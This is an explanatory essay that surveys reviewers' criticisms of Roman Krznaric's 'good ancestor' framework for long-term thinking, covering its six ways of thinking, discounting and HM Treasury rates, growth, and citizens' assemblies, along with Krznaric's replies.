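# Criticisms of Roman Krznaric's good-ancestor framework and his responses

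## What does Krznaric's good-ancestor framework claim?

Roman Krznaric is a social philosopher and popular author with a doctorate in political science. He taught the subject at Cambridge before leaving academia, according to Baillie Gifford (2021), an investment firm that interviewed him. He is a research fellow of the Long Now Foundation, a Californian non-profit that encourages people to think ten thousand years ahead. In *The Good Ancestor: How to Think Long Term in a Short-Term World* (2020), he argues that modern societies, especially rich ones, neglect future generations, and he proposes six habits of thought to correct this. The title comes from Jonas Salk, the immunologist who developed the first polio vaccine and who believed that the great question for civilisation was whether we are being good ancestors. Krznaric uses the term to mean people who act with the welfare of future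 generations in view.

Krznaric published a successor, *History for Tomorrow*, in July 2024. On his page for the book, he describes searching the last thousand years for precedents that might help with present problems, from climate breakdown to social media and AI. Roell, in *The best books on The Lessons of History*, counts ten such crises. The six ways of thinking come from the earlier book.

### Why societies neglect the future

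Krznaric starts with two parts of the brain, which he nicknames in the FUTURES Podcast's *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, an interview from around the time of publication. The "marshmallow brain" seeks immediate rewards. He says it is 80 million years old and that humans share it with rats. The name refers to a 1960s experiment in which children could earn a second marshmallow by leaving the first alone for fifteen minutes. Most of them, he says, snatched it. The "acorn brain", which he places in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex at the front of the head, does the planning and is only a couple of million years old. Humans plan ahead all the time, whereas a chimpanzee will strip a stick to poke into a termite hole but will never make a dozen such tools and put them aside for next week.

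Krznaric says the brain only partly explains short-sightedness. In The Irish Times' *Your 'marshmallow brain' vs your 'acorn brain'*, he argues that social, economic and political institutions strengthen our older, short-term impulse at the expense of the newer, long-term one. Apps give a small reward for every click, and an election is always coming. His argument moves from psychology to politics because he puts most of the blame on things that people built and could rebuild, rather than on old wiring they could do little about.

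He names six of these pressures in the Long Now Foundation's *Six Ways to Think Long Term*, his own summary of the book. Logan (2022), in *Book review*, sets each one opposite the way of thinking that answers it:

| Driver of short-termism | What Krznaric means by it | Way of thinking opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Tyranny of the clock | The speeding-up of time since the Middle Ages, with minute hands on most clocks by 1700 and second hands standard by 1800 | Deep-time humility |
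| Digital distraction | Technology that holds attention on the present moment | Legacy mindset |
| Political presentism | Politicians' fixation on the next election | Intergenerational justice |
| Speculative capitalism | Boom and bust, from the Dutch tulip bubble of 1637 to the crash of 2008 | Cathedral thinking |
| Networked uncertainty | Interdependent global risks that make even the near future hard to read | Holistic forecasting |
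| Perpetual progress | The pursuit of endless growth in GDP | A transcendent goal |

Some of the pairs fit better than others. A politician who thinks only as far as the next election plainly needs a reason to consider future generations, but it is less clear why thinking about one's legacy should be the particular remedy for smartphone distraction. The table is more useful as a memory aid than as a causal theory.

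Krznaric argues that all this pressure has led the living to colonise the future. He told Henderson, in *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking*, that people treat it as "a distant colonial outpost devoid of people" and dump ecological damage, technological risk and nuclear waste there. Krznaric, who is Australian, compares this to the British seizure of Australia, which drew on the legal doctrine of *terra nullius*, or nobody's land. He coined the term *tempus nullius*, nobody's time, for the present attitude. Colonised peoples could at least resist, he points out, whereas the unborn cannot block a bridge as civil rights marchers did, go on a salt march, or vote. Krznaric (2020), in *Does Democracy Need a Time Rebellion?*, calls their exclusion a design flaw in democracy, whatever its electoral system.

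Krznaric gives several reasons for this duty to future generations. One is how many people they will include. He cites an estimate by the writer Richard Fisher that 6.75 trillion people will be born over the next 50,000 years if this century's birth rate holds, compared with 7.7 billion alive when Krznaric wrote and around 100 billion who lived and died in the previous 50,000 years. He also applies the Golden Rule across generations, so that we treat later ones as we would have wanted earlier ones to treat us. In Earth4All's *Decolonising future generations through long-term thinking*, he argues that the global North violates the rights of future people, especially those of the global South, when it dumps its damage on them.

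These grounds can support different conclusions. The arithmetic gives more weight to a future with more people in it, while the Golden Rule requires only decent treatment of whoever is born. Krznaric uses them side by side, and he has little need to choose among them when arguing against plain neglect of future people, since all of them condemn it. That neglect includes economists' habit of discounting, which means counting benefits for less the further off they are.

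### The six ways to think long term

Krznaric presents the six ways as a "cognitive toolkit" and says they are not a blueprint for a new economic or political system. He says "long-term" should mean at least a hundred years.

Deep-time humility means grasping how brief the human story is. Krznaric borrows an example from the writer John McPhee, who likened the Earth's history to the old English yard, the distance from a king's nose to the end of his outstretched arm. On that scale, one stroke of a nail file across the tip of the middle finger would erase human history. The idea is partly meant to induce some shame. Krznaric asks what right people had to endanger, in a couple of centuries, a living world that took billions of years to evolve.

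Krznaric's legacy mindset concerns how later people will remember us. He rejects the kind of legacy sought by an oligarch who wants an art gallery wing named after him, and he thinks the ordinary wish to leave something to one's children does not reach far enough. He admires Future Library, a work by the artist Katie Paterson. Every year for a century, starting in 2014, a writer contributes a text that nobody will read until 2114, when the organisers will print the whole collection on paper from a thousand trees now growing outside Oslo. Margaret Atwood, the first contributor, will never meet the book's readers.

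A person could want to be remembered well out of vanity, but intergenerational justice is about what we owe future generations. Krznaric's example is seventh-generation decision-making, in which a community weighs each decision by its effects seven generations on. He attributes the practice to the Oglala Lakota among other Native American peoples. He adapts the idea to his audience, and told the FUTURES Podcast that when he briefed British MPs, he suggested they think at least thirty or fifty years ahead.

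Cathedral thinking is the practice of starting projects with a horizon of decades or centuries. The name comes from the work of medieval masons, but Krznaric also likes the more humble example of the London sewers, which Joseph Bazalgette built after the "Great Stink" of 1858. He jokes that "sewer thinking" might be a better term. The Irish Times points out that Bazalgette lived to see the work finished, after eighteen years. The sewers therefore qualify because of how long they were meant to serve, and Londoners still use them.

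In holistic forecasting, Krznaric sketches three broad paths for civilisation rather than trying to predict events, which he thinks most professional forecasters do badly. On the first path, Breakdown, societies carry on as they are until institutions collapse. Reform, which he considers more likely, consists of piecemeal responses that only delay the collapse. Transformation is a deep change of values and institutions, for instance towards economies that no longer depend on growth. A shock can move a society from one path to another. His example in 2020 was Covid-19, which he hoped would lead to lasting institutions, as the Second World War had led to the World Health Organisation and the welfare states. The sketch is hardly neutral, since he counts "green growth" as Reform and therefore as insufficient.

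The sixth way is to adopt a transcendent goal, a purpose for the species as a whole. Krznaric uses the Greek word *telos* for it. He proposes one-planet thriving, which means meeting the needs of present and future people within the Earth's ecological limits.

### Why the sixth way matters most

Krznaric acknowledged early on that many people with long horizons have done monstrous things, anticipating an objection rather than responding to a reviewer. In the podcast, he remarked unprompted that Hitler wanted to found a Thousand Year Reich, that North Korea's rulers plan for their own family's succession, and that he saw nothing "inherently good about long-termism". He repeats the point in the Long Now Foundation essay and adds a milder example from business, the boast of Gus Levy, a former head of Goldman Sachs, that the bank was greedy but "long-term greedy".

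The concession that long-term thinking can serve a tyranny as well as a seed bank implies that four of the six ways are skills anyone could use for any purpose. A dictator can have a legacy mindset and practise cathedral thinking. Krznaric answers that intergenerational justice and the transcendent goal must guide the other four. Justice helps by bringing in the interests of people who cannot speak up, but it leaves open what a good life for them would be and how to choose between two projects that are both meant to provide it. The transcendent goal, one-planet thriving, has to settle those questions.

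Krznaric defines the goal using two rules from the ecological economist Herman Daly. People should not use resources faster than the Earth regenerates them, so they should, for example, cut timber only as fast as it grows back. They also should not produce more waste than the Earth can absorb. Krznaric cites the Global Footprint Network's estimate that humanity uses about 1.6 Earths a year. He puts living within these limits first, as a mountaineer gets the base camp in order before trying the summit. Once people have learned to live on one planet, he says, they can terraform Mars as much as they like.

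Daly's rules, however, would not rule out the Thousand Year Reich, because a brutal regime that cut its timber slowly and kept its emissions down would satisfy both of them. Krznaric told Henderson that one-planet thriving means meeting "the needs of all within the means of the planet", and the first half of that definition excludes such a regime. He dwells on the ecological half, so readers can easily mistake the goal for a carbon budget. Without "the needs of all", the goal could not distinguish between his own examples as he intends.

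Krznaric bases a programme of reforms on this goal, and he finds much of it already under way among "time rebels", his name for the campaigners, lawyers, artists and officials who act for future generations. In law, he supports rights for people not yet born, legal personhood for rivers and mountains, and a crime of ecocide that the International Criminal Court could try. His political proposals include official guardians of the future, modelled on the Future Generations Commissioner in Wales, more power for cities, and citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot. He wants to strengthen democracy rather than suspend it, and defends it by citing a country ranking, the Intergenerational Solidarity Index. His economic reforms include a tax on share trades that depends on how long the owner held the shares, an end to quarterly reporting, and a circular economy, in which one firm's waste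 is another's raw material. These reforms draw on the economist Kate Raworth's "doughnut" model, in which an economy meets everyone's needs without crossing planetary boundaries.

### Longtermism, and Krznaric's looser word

Longtermism in the strict sense is the separate view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have done the most to spread it. Longtermists argue that future people matter morally, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that what we do now can affect whether they exist and how well they live. They therefore give great weight to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

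Krznaric's vocabulary in 2020 is easy to confuse with that of the philosophy of longtermism. In the podcast he uses "long-termism" for long-term thinking of any kind, including the Goldman Sachs kind, so a favourable remark he made about it that year is not evidence that he agreed with MacAskill or Ord. Others blur the distinction too. In *Longtermism*, a critical account for scholars in the environmental humanities, Muñoz-Sueiro tries to distinguish the philosophy from long-term thinking in general. But she writes that she first heard of longtermism at a gathering of Spanish basket weavers, from a member of the Long Now Foundation who urged the audience to be good ancestors.

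### How readers received it

Jones (2020), in *Book Review*, published on the comment site of the *British Journal of General Practice*, found the book clearly written and surprisingly uplifting on a subject that tends to produce despair. He thought Krznaric was convincing on why representative democracies deal badly with slow problems, and most of the political and economic campaigners in the book were new to him. His one worry was that it "might mainly be read by people already disposed to long-term thinking", and he advised readers to buy a second copy for someone who wasn't already so inclined.

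Krznaric's web page for *The Good Ancestor* quotes Jones calling it an excellent book but leaves out the worry he raises next. The other endorsers lend that worry some support. They include the environmental writer George Monbiot, a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, the co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, and two people whose work Krznaric holds up as a model, Katie Paterson and the Welsh commissioner. Publishers do not collect endorsements from sceptics, so the list shows who liked the book but cannot show who else read it.

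Less friendly readers criticise the framework itself. Some find its ideas familiar, or think that two nicknames for the brain and six headings oversimplify a hard subject. A reviewer in Resilience (*The Good Ancestor*, 2021) called it "the best book of all" for making her think, but also likened the six ways to a "TED Talk bullet list" whose words sound as though they ought to mean something. A similar criticism is that the framework is vague, and that someone who accepts all six ways may still not know what to do. Others object that it presents a post-growth, green political programme as a duty to the unborn. The last complaint is about priorities, because Krznaric lists AI and engineered pandemics among the dangers ahead but chose an ecological goal for the species.

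## Is the framework too simple or too vague to guide decisions?

Readers who call *The Good Ancestor* simple or vague can mean different things. Andrew Anthony, who reviewed it for The Observer, found its ideas familiar and could not tell whether its solutions were workable or utopian. Duncan Green, who writes about development for Oxfam, thought Krznaric avoided the trade-offs. A book can help someone make a decision even if it is unoriginal or badly written, but it is much less useful if it leaves out the downsides of its proposals or how anyone might carry them out.

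### Familiar ideas and padded prose

Derek Sivers, who rates the books he reads on his website, gave *The Good Ancestor* 2 out of 10 in January 2021. He had pre-ordered it because of its title, but struggled to find the interesting ideas in a "clutter of obvious and unnecessary sentences", though he still copied out several dozen passages. Michael Pawlyn, writing for architects in the RIBA Journal, called it a "brilliant, concise treatise", so the complaint about style is at least partly a matter of taste.

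Krznaric doesn't claim much originality. He told the FUTURES Podcast that he "stole a lot of great ideas" from other thinkers. One came from Janine Benyus, a founder of biomimicry, who observes that species last for thousands of generations by looking after the place that will look after their offspring. The Golden Rule is ancient, and its age doesn't make it a worse rule. Simplicity does harm when it removes something a decision-maker needs, and Green thought Krznaric's framework had this problem.

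### The missing trade-offs

In *How to be a Good Ancestor*, Green (2020) wrote as an admirer of Krznaric, whose 2008 Oxfam paper, *How Change Happens*, had led him to think about change as a subject in its own right. Green later used the paper's title for his own book. He called *The Good Ancestor* significant and its ideas huge, but he thought Krznaric had stayed in a comfort zone where heroic campaigners face venal capitalists and pursue solutions that are obviously right.

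Green's best example is the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which Krznaric used to pick out countries that combine democracy with long-term policy. Green was excited by this and expected to read next how those countries had done it. Krznaric instead moved on to his own proposals, including citizens' assemblies and other experiments that Green considered hopeful but pretty small. Green thought this showed a general preference for sweeping new ideas over messy, incremental progress.

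This is a serious criticism. A country that invests heavily in its future has usually had to persuade present voters to go without something. A minister who wanted to do the same would need to know what those voters gave up, who objected and what the government conceded to them, but a ranking doesn't include this information.

Krznaric's practical advice can have the same gap. When the podcast's host asked what people could do today, he suggested that they ask themselves, while shopping, whether a good ancestor would buy an avocado flown in from Peru. That question considers the climate but not the Peruvian grower, who may have children to support with the proceeds. The choice of avocado may not matter much, since Krznaric argues in the book that individual lifestyle choices add up to little unless politics scales them up. But government decisions raise the same difficulty.

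### How far ahead is long term?

Krznaric advises MPs to think at least 30 or 50 years ahead, which is less than his own minimum of 100 years. In the podcast, recorded before the book came out, he also puts seven generations at 150 or 200 years and asks what we are doing for the people who will be born over the next 50,000 years.

In the same interview, he explains the difference as a matter of "packaging". Some audiences will not listen to indigenous cosmology, so he chooses his language to suit them. He disagrees with the very rich fund managers he has met about capitalism, but they are as interested as he is in what they will leave behind, so he talks to them about legacy.

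That is mostly convincing, because the figures serve different purposes. He uses 50,000 years to define whose interests count, and 30 to 50 years as a horizon he thinks a politician might be willing to try. For some decisions, the choice of horizon hardly matters. Cutting carbon emissions, for example, looks worthwhile on any of them.

The explanation fails when the best decision depends on how far ahead people plan. Suppose a coastal town can either build a sea wall that will last fifty years or start moving inland, which costs more now but will keep people dry for two centuries. An MP who followed Krznaric's advice could justify building the wall, while a council that thought seven generations ahead would probably choose to move. Both are trying to be good ancestors, and Krznaric gives them no rule for settling the disagreement. Four years later, the podcast EU Scream (2024) interviewed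 him, and its introduction to the episode still listed the number of generations to plan for among the "thorny questions".

### The discounting test

Economists use discounting for choices like the sea wall, but Krznaric rejects it. In the 2020 podcast he calls it "gross intergenerational injustice" and says that governments basically take no account of benefits more than 50 years ahead.

A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r* is the annual discount rate. The British Treasury's headline rate was 3.5% from 2003 until autumn 2026, according to York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. At a constant 3.5%, £1 million is worth about £179,000 today if it arrives in 50 years and £32,000 if it arrives in 100.

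Krznaric is right that this drastically reduces the value placed on the future, but £179,000 could still decide whether a tidal power scheme goes ahead. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance issued in February, lowered the Treasury's discount rate to 3% from year 31 and 2.5% from year 76, because nobody knows what the right rate will be so far ahead. It also set a much lower rate for effects on health and life, starting at 1.5%.

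The rules have since moved further in Krznaric's direction. The Treasury updated *The Green Book*, its manual for judging public spending, on 28 October 2026, and the headline discount rate is now 3%. The change followed an independent review by two economists, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which recommended 3% for the first 30 years, then 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

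| Method | £1 million in 50 years is worth today | £1 million in 100 years is worth today |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 3.5% | £179,000 | £32,000 |
| Treasury guidance, February 2026 | £197,000 | £51,000 |
| The same guidance, leaving out impatience | £248,000 | £77,000 |
| Freeman and Groom's recommended rates | £251,000 | £78,000 |
| Treasury guidance for health effects, February 2026 | £495,000 | £276,000 |

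Krznaric's argument against discounting is stronger than his description of how it is done. He says economists justify it by arguing that later generations will be richer and have better technology, and he replies that wealth will not help anyone refreeze Greenland's ice sheet. Expected growth in consumption did account for the largest part of the old 3.5% rate, two percentage points, because an extra pound benefits a richer person less. Another point allowed for catastrophes that might upset the calculation, and only half a point was for impatience, the preference for having things sooner.

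The Treasury had already conceded some of Krznaric's moral case. Its February guidance cites the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which concluded that impatience cannot ethically justify significant and irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. Officials appraising anything with a horizon beyond 50 years therefore had to repeat the calculation without allowing for impatience.

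Economists also have a reply about the ice sheet. If nature becomes scarcer as people get richer, they can raise the value they put on it each year and leave the discount rate alone. If the value of a natural benefit grows by 2% a year, £1 million of it at today's prices, arriving in 50 years, is worth about £482,000 now instead of £179,000. Freeman and Groom prefer this method to a special environmental rate. But someone still has to price the benefit, and it is hard to see what the price of an ice sheet would be if nothing can replace it, so Krznaric's objection is strongest there.

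Krznaric doesn't say what officials should use instead of discounting, and abolishing it would also cause problems. At a discount rate of 3.5%, a scheme that yields £1,000 a year for ever is worth about £29,000 today. With no discounting and Krznaric's horizon of 50,000 years, it is worth £50 million, and people now alive, including the poor, would have to make almost any sacrifice to pay for it. Herman Daly's two rules, on regeneration and waste, limit what a society may do, but officials cannot use them to choose between a hospital and a flood barrier when both stay within the limit. Krznaric partly saw this problem. After stating the rules in the podcast, he said that they "could sound really glib" and that the hard work lay in putting them into practice.

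Freeman and Groom's review gives some idea of a fuller answer. They would start with a discount rate of 1.5% for projects that pay off most when society is in deep trouble, such as preparing for pandemics. For projects that affect later generations, they want officials to publish the undiscounted benefits over time so that people can debate fairness openly. Beyond 125 years, they would replace the standard rates with an explicit analysis of welfare. Critics could dispute each of these choices, but they are specific enough for an official to apply right away.

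### Workable or utopian?

Krznaric would not take "utopian" as an insult. In a passage of the book that Sivers copied out, utopia moves ten steps away whenever we take ten steps towards it, and its purpose is to make us advance. This defends having distant goals, but Anthony questioned whether the proposals would work, and the answer varies by proposal.

Some of the measures Krznaric supports already exist. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, and a river in New Zealand has legal personhood. He especially likes Future Design, a Japanese movement that brings residents together to plan for their town. One group speaks as people of the present, while the other puts on ceremonial green kimonos and imagines living in 2060. He says the second group comes up with much more radical plans for health care, education and the environment. A council could quickly copy this procedure, though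 the residents of 2060 might not welcome a radical plan. Giving up economic growth has no such precedent, since no rich country has done so deliberately and stayed prosperous. Krznaric himself expected Our Children's Trust to lose its lawsuits against American governments for a right to a healthy atmosphere.

Green asked whether books need a theory of change, meaning an account of who would have to do what for their proposals to happen. He had raised similar doubts about *Doughnut Economics* by Krznaric's partner, Kate Raworth. He wrote that Raworth "well and truly shut me up" by founding the Doughnut Economics Action Lab and getting cities such as Amsterdam to adopt the model. He looked forward to a Good Ancestor Lab.

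Krznaric had given a kind of answer in the podcast, a few weeks before Green wrote. He said that societies that want to change first change the stories they tell about progress and human nature, then build new institutions on them, rather than "tinker around with the tax rates". In the book, he takes a precedent from an opponent, the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman and his allies spent nearly half a century spreading free-market ideas through universities, think tanks, newspapers and parties, and in the 1980s those ideas displaced Keynesian economics. Friedman also held that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change.

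So Krznaric does have a theory, which is to prepare the ideas and then wait for the crisis. But Friedman's allies had policies ready as well as a story, including a rule for the growth of the money supply. Krznaric has policies too, but his proposed tax on share trades is tinkering with tax rates in the ordinary sense of the phrase. He probably means that the story should come first and the tax later.

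His evidence for that order is mixed. He credits a 1787 poster of the slave ship Brookes with helping to galvanise the campaign against the slave trade, and Lewis Hine's photographs of child workers with bringing about new labour laws. Both served campaigns that sought a specific law. He also concedes that artists have been making work about deep time for two hundred years without overcoming the short-termism of the factory clock or the iPhone, which suggests that stories alone are not enough.

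By 2024 Krznaric was putting more weight on confrontation. He told EU Scream that it was too late to leave today's problems "to simmer on the low flame of gradualism", and that disruptive movements were needed to speed up change. In his interview with Roell that September he described the radical flank effect, in which a militant group makes a mainstream movement look reasonable by comparison, as Malcolm X and the Black Panthers did for Martin Luther King. Here he comes closer to what Green wanted, because he specifies who would bring about change and how.

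This is slightly at odds with what Krznaric said on the podcast, where he argued that struggles for rights always take at least half a century. He gave the example of British women, who first organised for the vote in 1867 and needed more than 50 years to win it. It took that long even though the suffragettes were extremely disruptive. He also accepted that a civil servant in Brussels has good reason to work within the system and make room there for others.

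### Does he choose only the history that suits him?

Like the argument about disruptive movements, most of *History for Tomorrow* rests on history. The book partly provides the study Green had asked for, since it looks at how particular societies, including Finland and the Indian state of Kerala, became more equal. In *Does History Have Lessons for the Future?*, the historian Peter McPhee praises the startling breadth of the research and finds most of the examples convincing in detail, but calls many of them "highly selective". He says Krznaric attributes Finland's egalitarian success solely to women's strong role in politics and fails to mention the forests and minerals that made the country rich.

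McPhee's sharpest criticism concerns citizens' assemblies. Krznaric admired how about a hundred people in an Irish assembly on biodiversity reached radical, well-informed conclusions, but he had played a major role in briefing them. McPhee says some would call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. He adds that Krznaric does not dwell on assemblies that came to the "wrong" conclusions, such as those in rural Queensland that oppose renewable energy projects, or the French ones that followed the *gilets jaunes* protests and turned into "pointless talkfests". These counterexamples are weaker than they look. The French debates were mostly meetings that anyone could attend, whereas Krznaric argues for assemblies whose members are chosen by lot. The point about the briefing is harder to answer, because whoever briefs an assembly can steer it.

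Krznaric anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. The blogger Resident Judge (2025), in *‘History for Tomorrow’ by Roman Krznaric*, raises this danger and quotes his defence from page 7 of the book, that all historical writing is selective and that historians should above all be clear about their approach. The blogger thinks the charge is unfair, partly because Krznaric's footnotes include works that argue against his views.

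When Roell raised this objection in the interview, Krznaric agreed that one could draw almost any lesson from history, and said that everyone, including economists, cherry-picks. He called his own method "systematic cherry picking with an honesty and transparency to it". He had started with ten challenges from the academic literature on civilisational collapse and existential risk, then looked for relevant episodes from the last thousand years. He kept those that offered inspiration as well as warnings, and preferred cases in which ordinary people had brought about the change.

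Krznaric deserves credit for his openness, but it doesn't solve the problem, because one of his filters selects for success. Anyone who looks only at movements that had a radical flank and won cannot tell whether the flank helped. They would also need to look at movements that had a radical flank and lost, and at movements that won without one. Krznaric's method can show that something has happened and so could happen again, but not how often it works.

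That is enough for much of the book, but not for the stronger claim McPhee finds in it, that only radical-flank action ultimately achieves fundamental change. Despite his objections, McPhee finds the five closing reasons for hope "incontrovertible", and these are modest claims, for instance that disruptive movements *can* change the system and that other futures are possible. Resident Judge, who gave the book 8 out of 10, also worries that so many of the hopeful examples come from societies that no longer exist.

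Krznaric does not appear to have answered Anthony, Sivers, Green or McPhee directly. The closest thing to a response is his web page for *The Good Ancestor*, which quotes Anthony's review as "A philosopher's contribution to saving the world" but leaves out its reservations, as it does with Jones's review.

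## Is it a partisan programme?

An admiring reviewer in Resilience doubted that anyone would agree with everything in *The Good Ancestor* or disagree with its main point, that we should consider the people who will live here after us. The charge of partisanship concerns what the book adds to that point. Conservatives, socialists and believers in free markets can all care about someone born in 2150, but Krznaric ties that concern to post-growth economics, the doughnut model of his wife, Kate Raworth, and support for Extinction Rebellion, the climate movement known for blocking roads. Gess (2022), in *Interaction with The Good Ancestor*, read the book as a call to overthrow "an outmoded system" and replace it with a radical new order.

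Krznaric is entitled to his politics. The complaint is fair only if he presents them as part of our duty to future people, even though a reader could accept that duty without sharing his politics.

### Pinker and the balloon

Krznaric disagrees about growth with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that life has improved enormously since the Enlightenment and can keep improving. On the FUTURES Podcast, Krznaric accepted much of this, saying that before modern medicine his partner would have had a high chance of dying while giving birth to their twins. But he compared Pinker to a child who keeps blowing up a balloon "with no idea that it could ever pop", and called for "post growth" economic models.

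Pinker could accept much of the reasoning behind this, including that future people matter, that they will need a stable climate and living soils, and that the world economy is damaging both. He devotes a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* to the environment and supports carbon pricing and nuclear power there, so the balloon remark is unfair to him. He and Krznaric disagree about whether economies can keep growing while reducing the damage fast enough. That depends on technology and economics, so greater concern for future generations can't settle it.

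Krznaric relies mainly on the S-curve, in which growth is fast at first, then slows and levels off. He says that nothing grows forever, neither a forest nor your children's feet. The curve shows that growth will stop but not when. According to Christman's *On Being a Good Ancestor* (2022), even the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill expects a steady-state economy eventually. GDP counts piano lessons as well as steel, so it can in principle rise faster than the use of materials.

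Krznaric calls the doughnut a post-growth model, but its creator, Raworth, advises readers in *Doughnut Economics* to be agnostic about growth and to design economies that can thrive whether or not GDP rises. The model also requires meeting everyone's needs, which may take a lot of growth in a poor country. Someone could therefore accept both one-planet thriving and the doughnut and still hope that GDP rises. Post-growth is a defensible but uncertain judgment about what the Earth's limits will require.

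### Edmund Burke's unborn

Conservatives have their own authority on duties between generations in Edmund Burke, whose *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and "those who are to be born". Krznaric dismissed Burke in the podcast as "ultra conservative" and said Burke opposed the French Revolution to preserve the power of the aristocrats and the monarchy. Earlier in the interview, Krznaric had compared his time rebels to the movements that brought about that revolution.

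This objection concerns Burke's motives and doesn't refute his idea of the partnership, which Krznaric more or less shares. Towards the end of the interview, Krznaric said we should recognise that "the living and the dead and the unborn" are all in the room with us, and credited the thought to Māori culture. He also described a very Burkean activity, joining volunteers to put fresh chalk on the White Horse of Uffington, a 3,000-year-old figure on an English hillside.

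In *Burkean Longtermism*, the essayist Aschenbrenner shares Krznaric's concern for the long term but reaches different conclusions. His great-grandmother witnessed the firebombing of Dresden, and her stories gave him a sense of the long arc of time. He concludes that people should put a lot of trust in institutions that have lasted, because people's own schemes for steering the future are likely to look foolish later. He suggests that a medieval long-term thinker might have decided to spread fundamentalist Christianity by force. He would rather protect whatever has done good over long periods, and his first example is economic growth. His worries include authoritarian China and falling birth rates.

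Krznaric begins with family too. He told New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (*Roman Krznaric*, 2020), that he imagines his daughter at 90, in 2100, dependent on other people and on the air and water around her. He moves from this to collective action and to "getting off economic growth". Two people can evidently share the premise and disagree about nearly everything Krznaric concludes from it.

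Krznaric offers an answer to Burke while discussing maintenance in general. He argues that people inherit fossil-fuel industries and unjust privileges along with robe makers and chalk horses, so they cannot decide which to keep just by respecting inheritance. "We've got to make a choice," he says. The test of time is also an awkward argument for growth. Aschenbrenner concedes that stagnation has arguably been the historical norm, which makes steady growth one of the less tested parts of our inheritance.

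### Christman and Campbell

Phil Christman, writing from the left in the Christian magazine *Plough*, complained that the book was not political enough and called it "a mostly unobjectionable bit of intellectual smooth jazz". He thought that, like much environmental writing, it blames "we" for ruining the Earth when it should blame the owners of capital, who have built an economy in which working people cannot eat without helping to wreck the planet. This puzzled him because Krznaric was willing to take controversial stands and had praised Extinction Rebellion.

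The critic is right about a habit of Krznaric's prose. The "we" in "We have colonised the future" makes a cleaner and a mine owner equally guilty. But the criticism does not fit all of Krznaric's views. In the podcast, he wanted to break up the big technology companies or put them in community or public hands, and joked that he had a bit of his grandfather's Marxism in him. He supports Extinction Rebellion, but rejected the belief among some climate activists that collapse is inevitable and near.

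Christman also doubted that the future is ours to manage. His main target was MacAskill, whose plans he thought overlooked how often events turn out to mean the opposite of what people intended. But he applied the point to good ancestors in general, and wanted to emphasise "good", which we partly control, rather than "ancestor", which we don't. He accused the Clock of the Long Now, a clock for the next 10,000 years that Krznaric admires, of colonising the future. Krznaric had already admitted to Henderson that there was a tension in the clock being funded mainly by Jeff Bezos, the man behind the "Buy Now" button, but he defended the clock as a symbolic work like a medieval cathedral.

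The two are closer on uncertainty than they look. Krznaric says that nothing in history is inevitable and that nobody could have predicted the spread of Christianity from an obscure sect. But a town building a reservoir has to guess how much water its residents' grandchildren will need, and it can't work out the right size from kindness alone.

Campbell (2022) made a more conservative criticism in *Review of "The Good Ancestor"*. Blake Campbell, then a student at Wesley Theological Seminary in Washington, wrote for the *Journal of Markets & Morality* but did not defend free markets or economic growth. He found Krznaric convincing on short-termism and called the book "a worthy read". His main complaint was "selective moralization". Campbell wrote that Krznaric asks readers to protect people who have no voice yet but never mentions abortion, which stops them from ever having one.

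Krznaric could reply that a duty to people who will exist does not include a duty to bring anyone into existence. Opponents of abortion would answer that a foetus already exists, and the good-ancestor framework cannot settle that dispute. In the podcast, he praised an Irish citizens' assembly for its "historic contribution" to the referendum on abortion, citing it as evidence that ordinary people can handle difficult questions. A reader who shares Campbell's view of abortion would be unlikely to see that contribution as a gain for the unborn.

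Campbell also objected that Krznaric assumes a universal goal for the species, although many people would rather choose their own goals. He thought Krznaric underestimated how much most parents already care about the world their children will live in. Krznaric doesn't deny that they care, but he wants them to care about other people's descendants too, and Campbell's individualists would want an argument for why they should.

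His most practical point is about energy. He says that Krznaric strongly denounces nuclear power while repeatedly stressing the threat of global warming. Someone worried about nuclear waste that will outlast any government can consistently do both. But the book's Intergenerational Solidarity Index gives nuclear power the same credit as renewables.

### Who are "we"?

Christman asked whom Krznaric blames, and Green asked who is supposed to put things right. Krznaric's passages about how "we" can redesign political and economic systems made Green imagine an environmentalist technocrat suddenly in charge. He asked how such people would take power, and what would happen if they disagreed about the best way to be a good ancestor. Krznaric's enthusiasm for planning also led Green to raise "the China problem", asking how environmentalists could reconcile their fascination with Chinese long-term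 policy and their concerns about human rights and neo-colonialism.

Krznaric had rejected rule by experts before Green's review appeared. When podcast host Luke Robert Mason suggested taking ecology and other long-term matters away from elected governments and managing them in an authoritarian way, Krznaric replied, "I don't agree with you." He was happy to take some decisions away from politicians, but didn't want to hand them to experts. He cited the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, where he said more than half of the nine members were former investment bankers with narrow interests.

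Krznaric would give the decisions to citizens' assemblies, whose members have no election to win and no corporate donors. He suggested replacing the House of Lords with a House of the Future on this model or, failing that, replacing its 92 hereditary peers. He told Henderson that "all the evidence" showed such assemblies were much better than politicians at long-term policy, but a handful of cases in Ireland, Belgium and Spain could not support so strong a claim.

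Random selection is a fair answer to who "we" are, since it gives supporters of every party a chance of a seat. It is also a demand of one movement. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Global Perspectives on Citizens’ Assemblies* lists an assembly on climate and ecological justice as the group's third demand. A procedure can be neutral even if some of its supporters are partisan, but somebody still has to set the question. When the British government planned a climate assembly, both it and Extinction Rebellion understood that the choice of target date would settle much of the decision. The government asked how to reach net zero emissions by 2050. DW's *Citizens' Assemblies* reports that Extinction Rebellion wanted 2025 and objected that the later date was "a death sentence for many people".

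Krznaric told Mason that there are many possible futures, and that a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and a Black Lives Matter activist want very different ones. He said humanity still needs "a single guiding transcendent goal", and that most visions of the future can fit within one-planet thriving.

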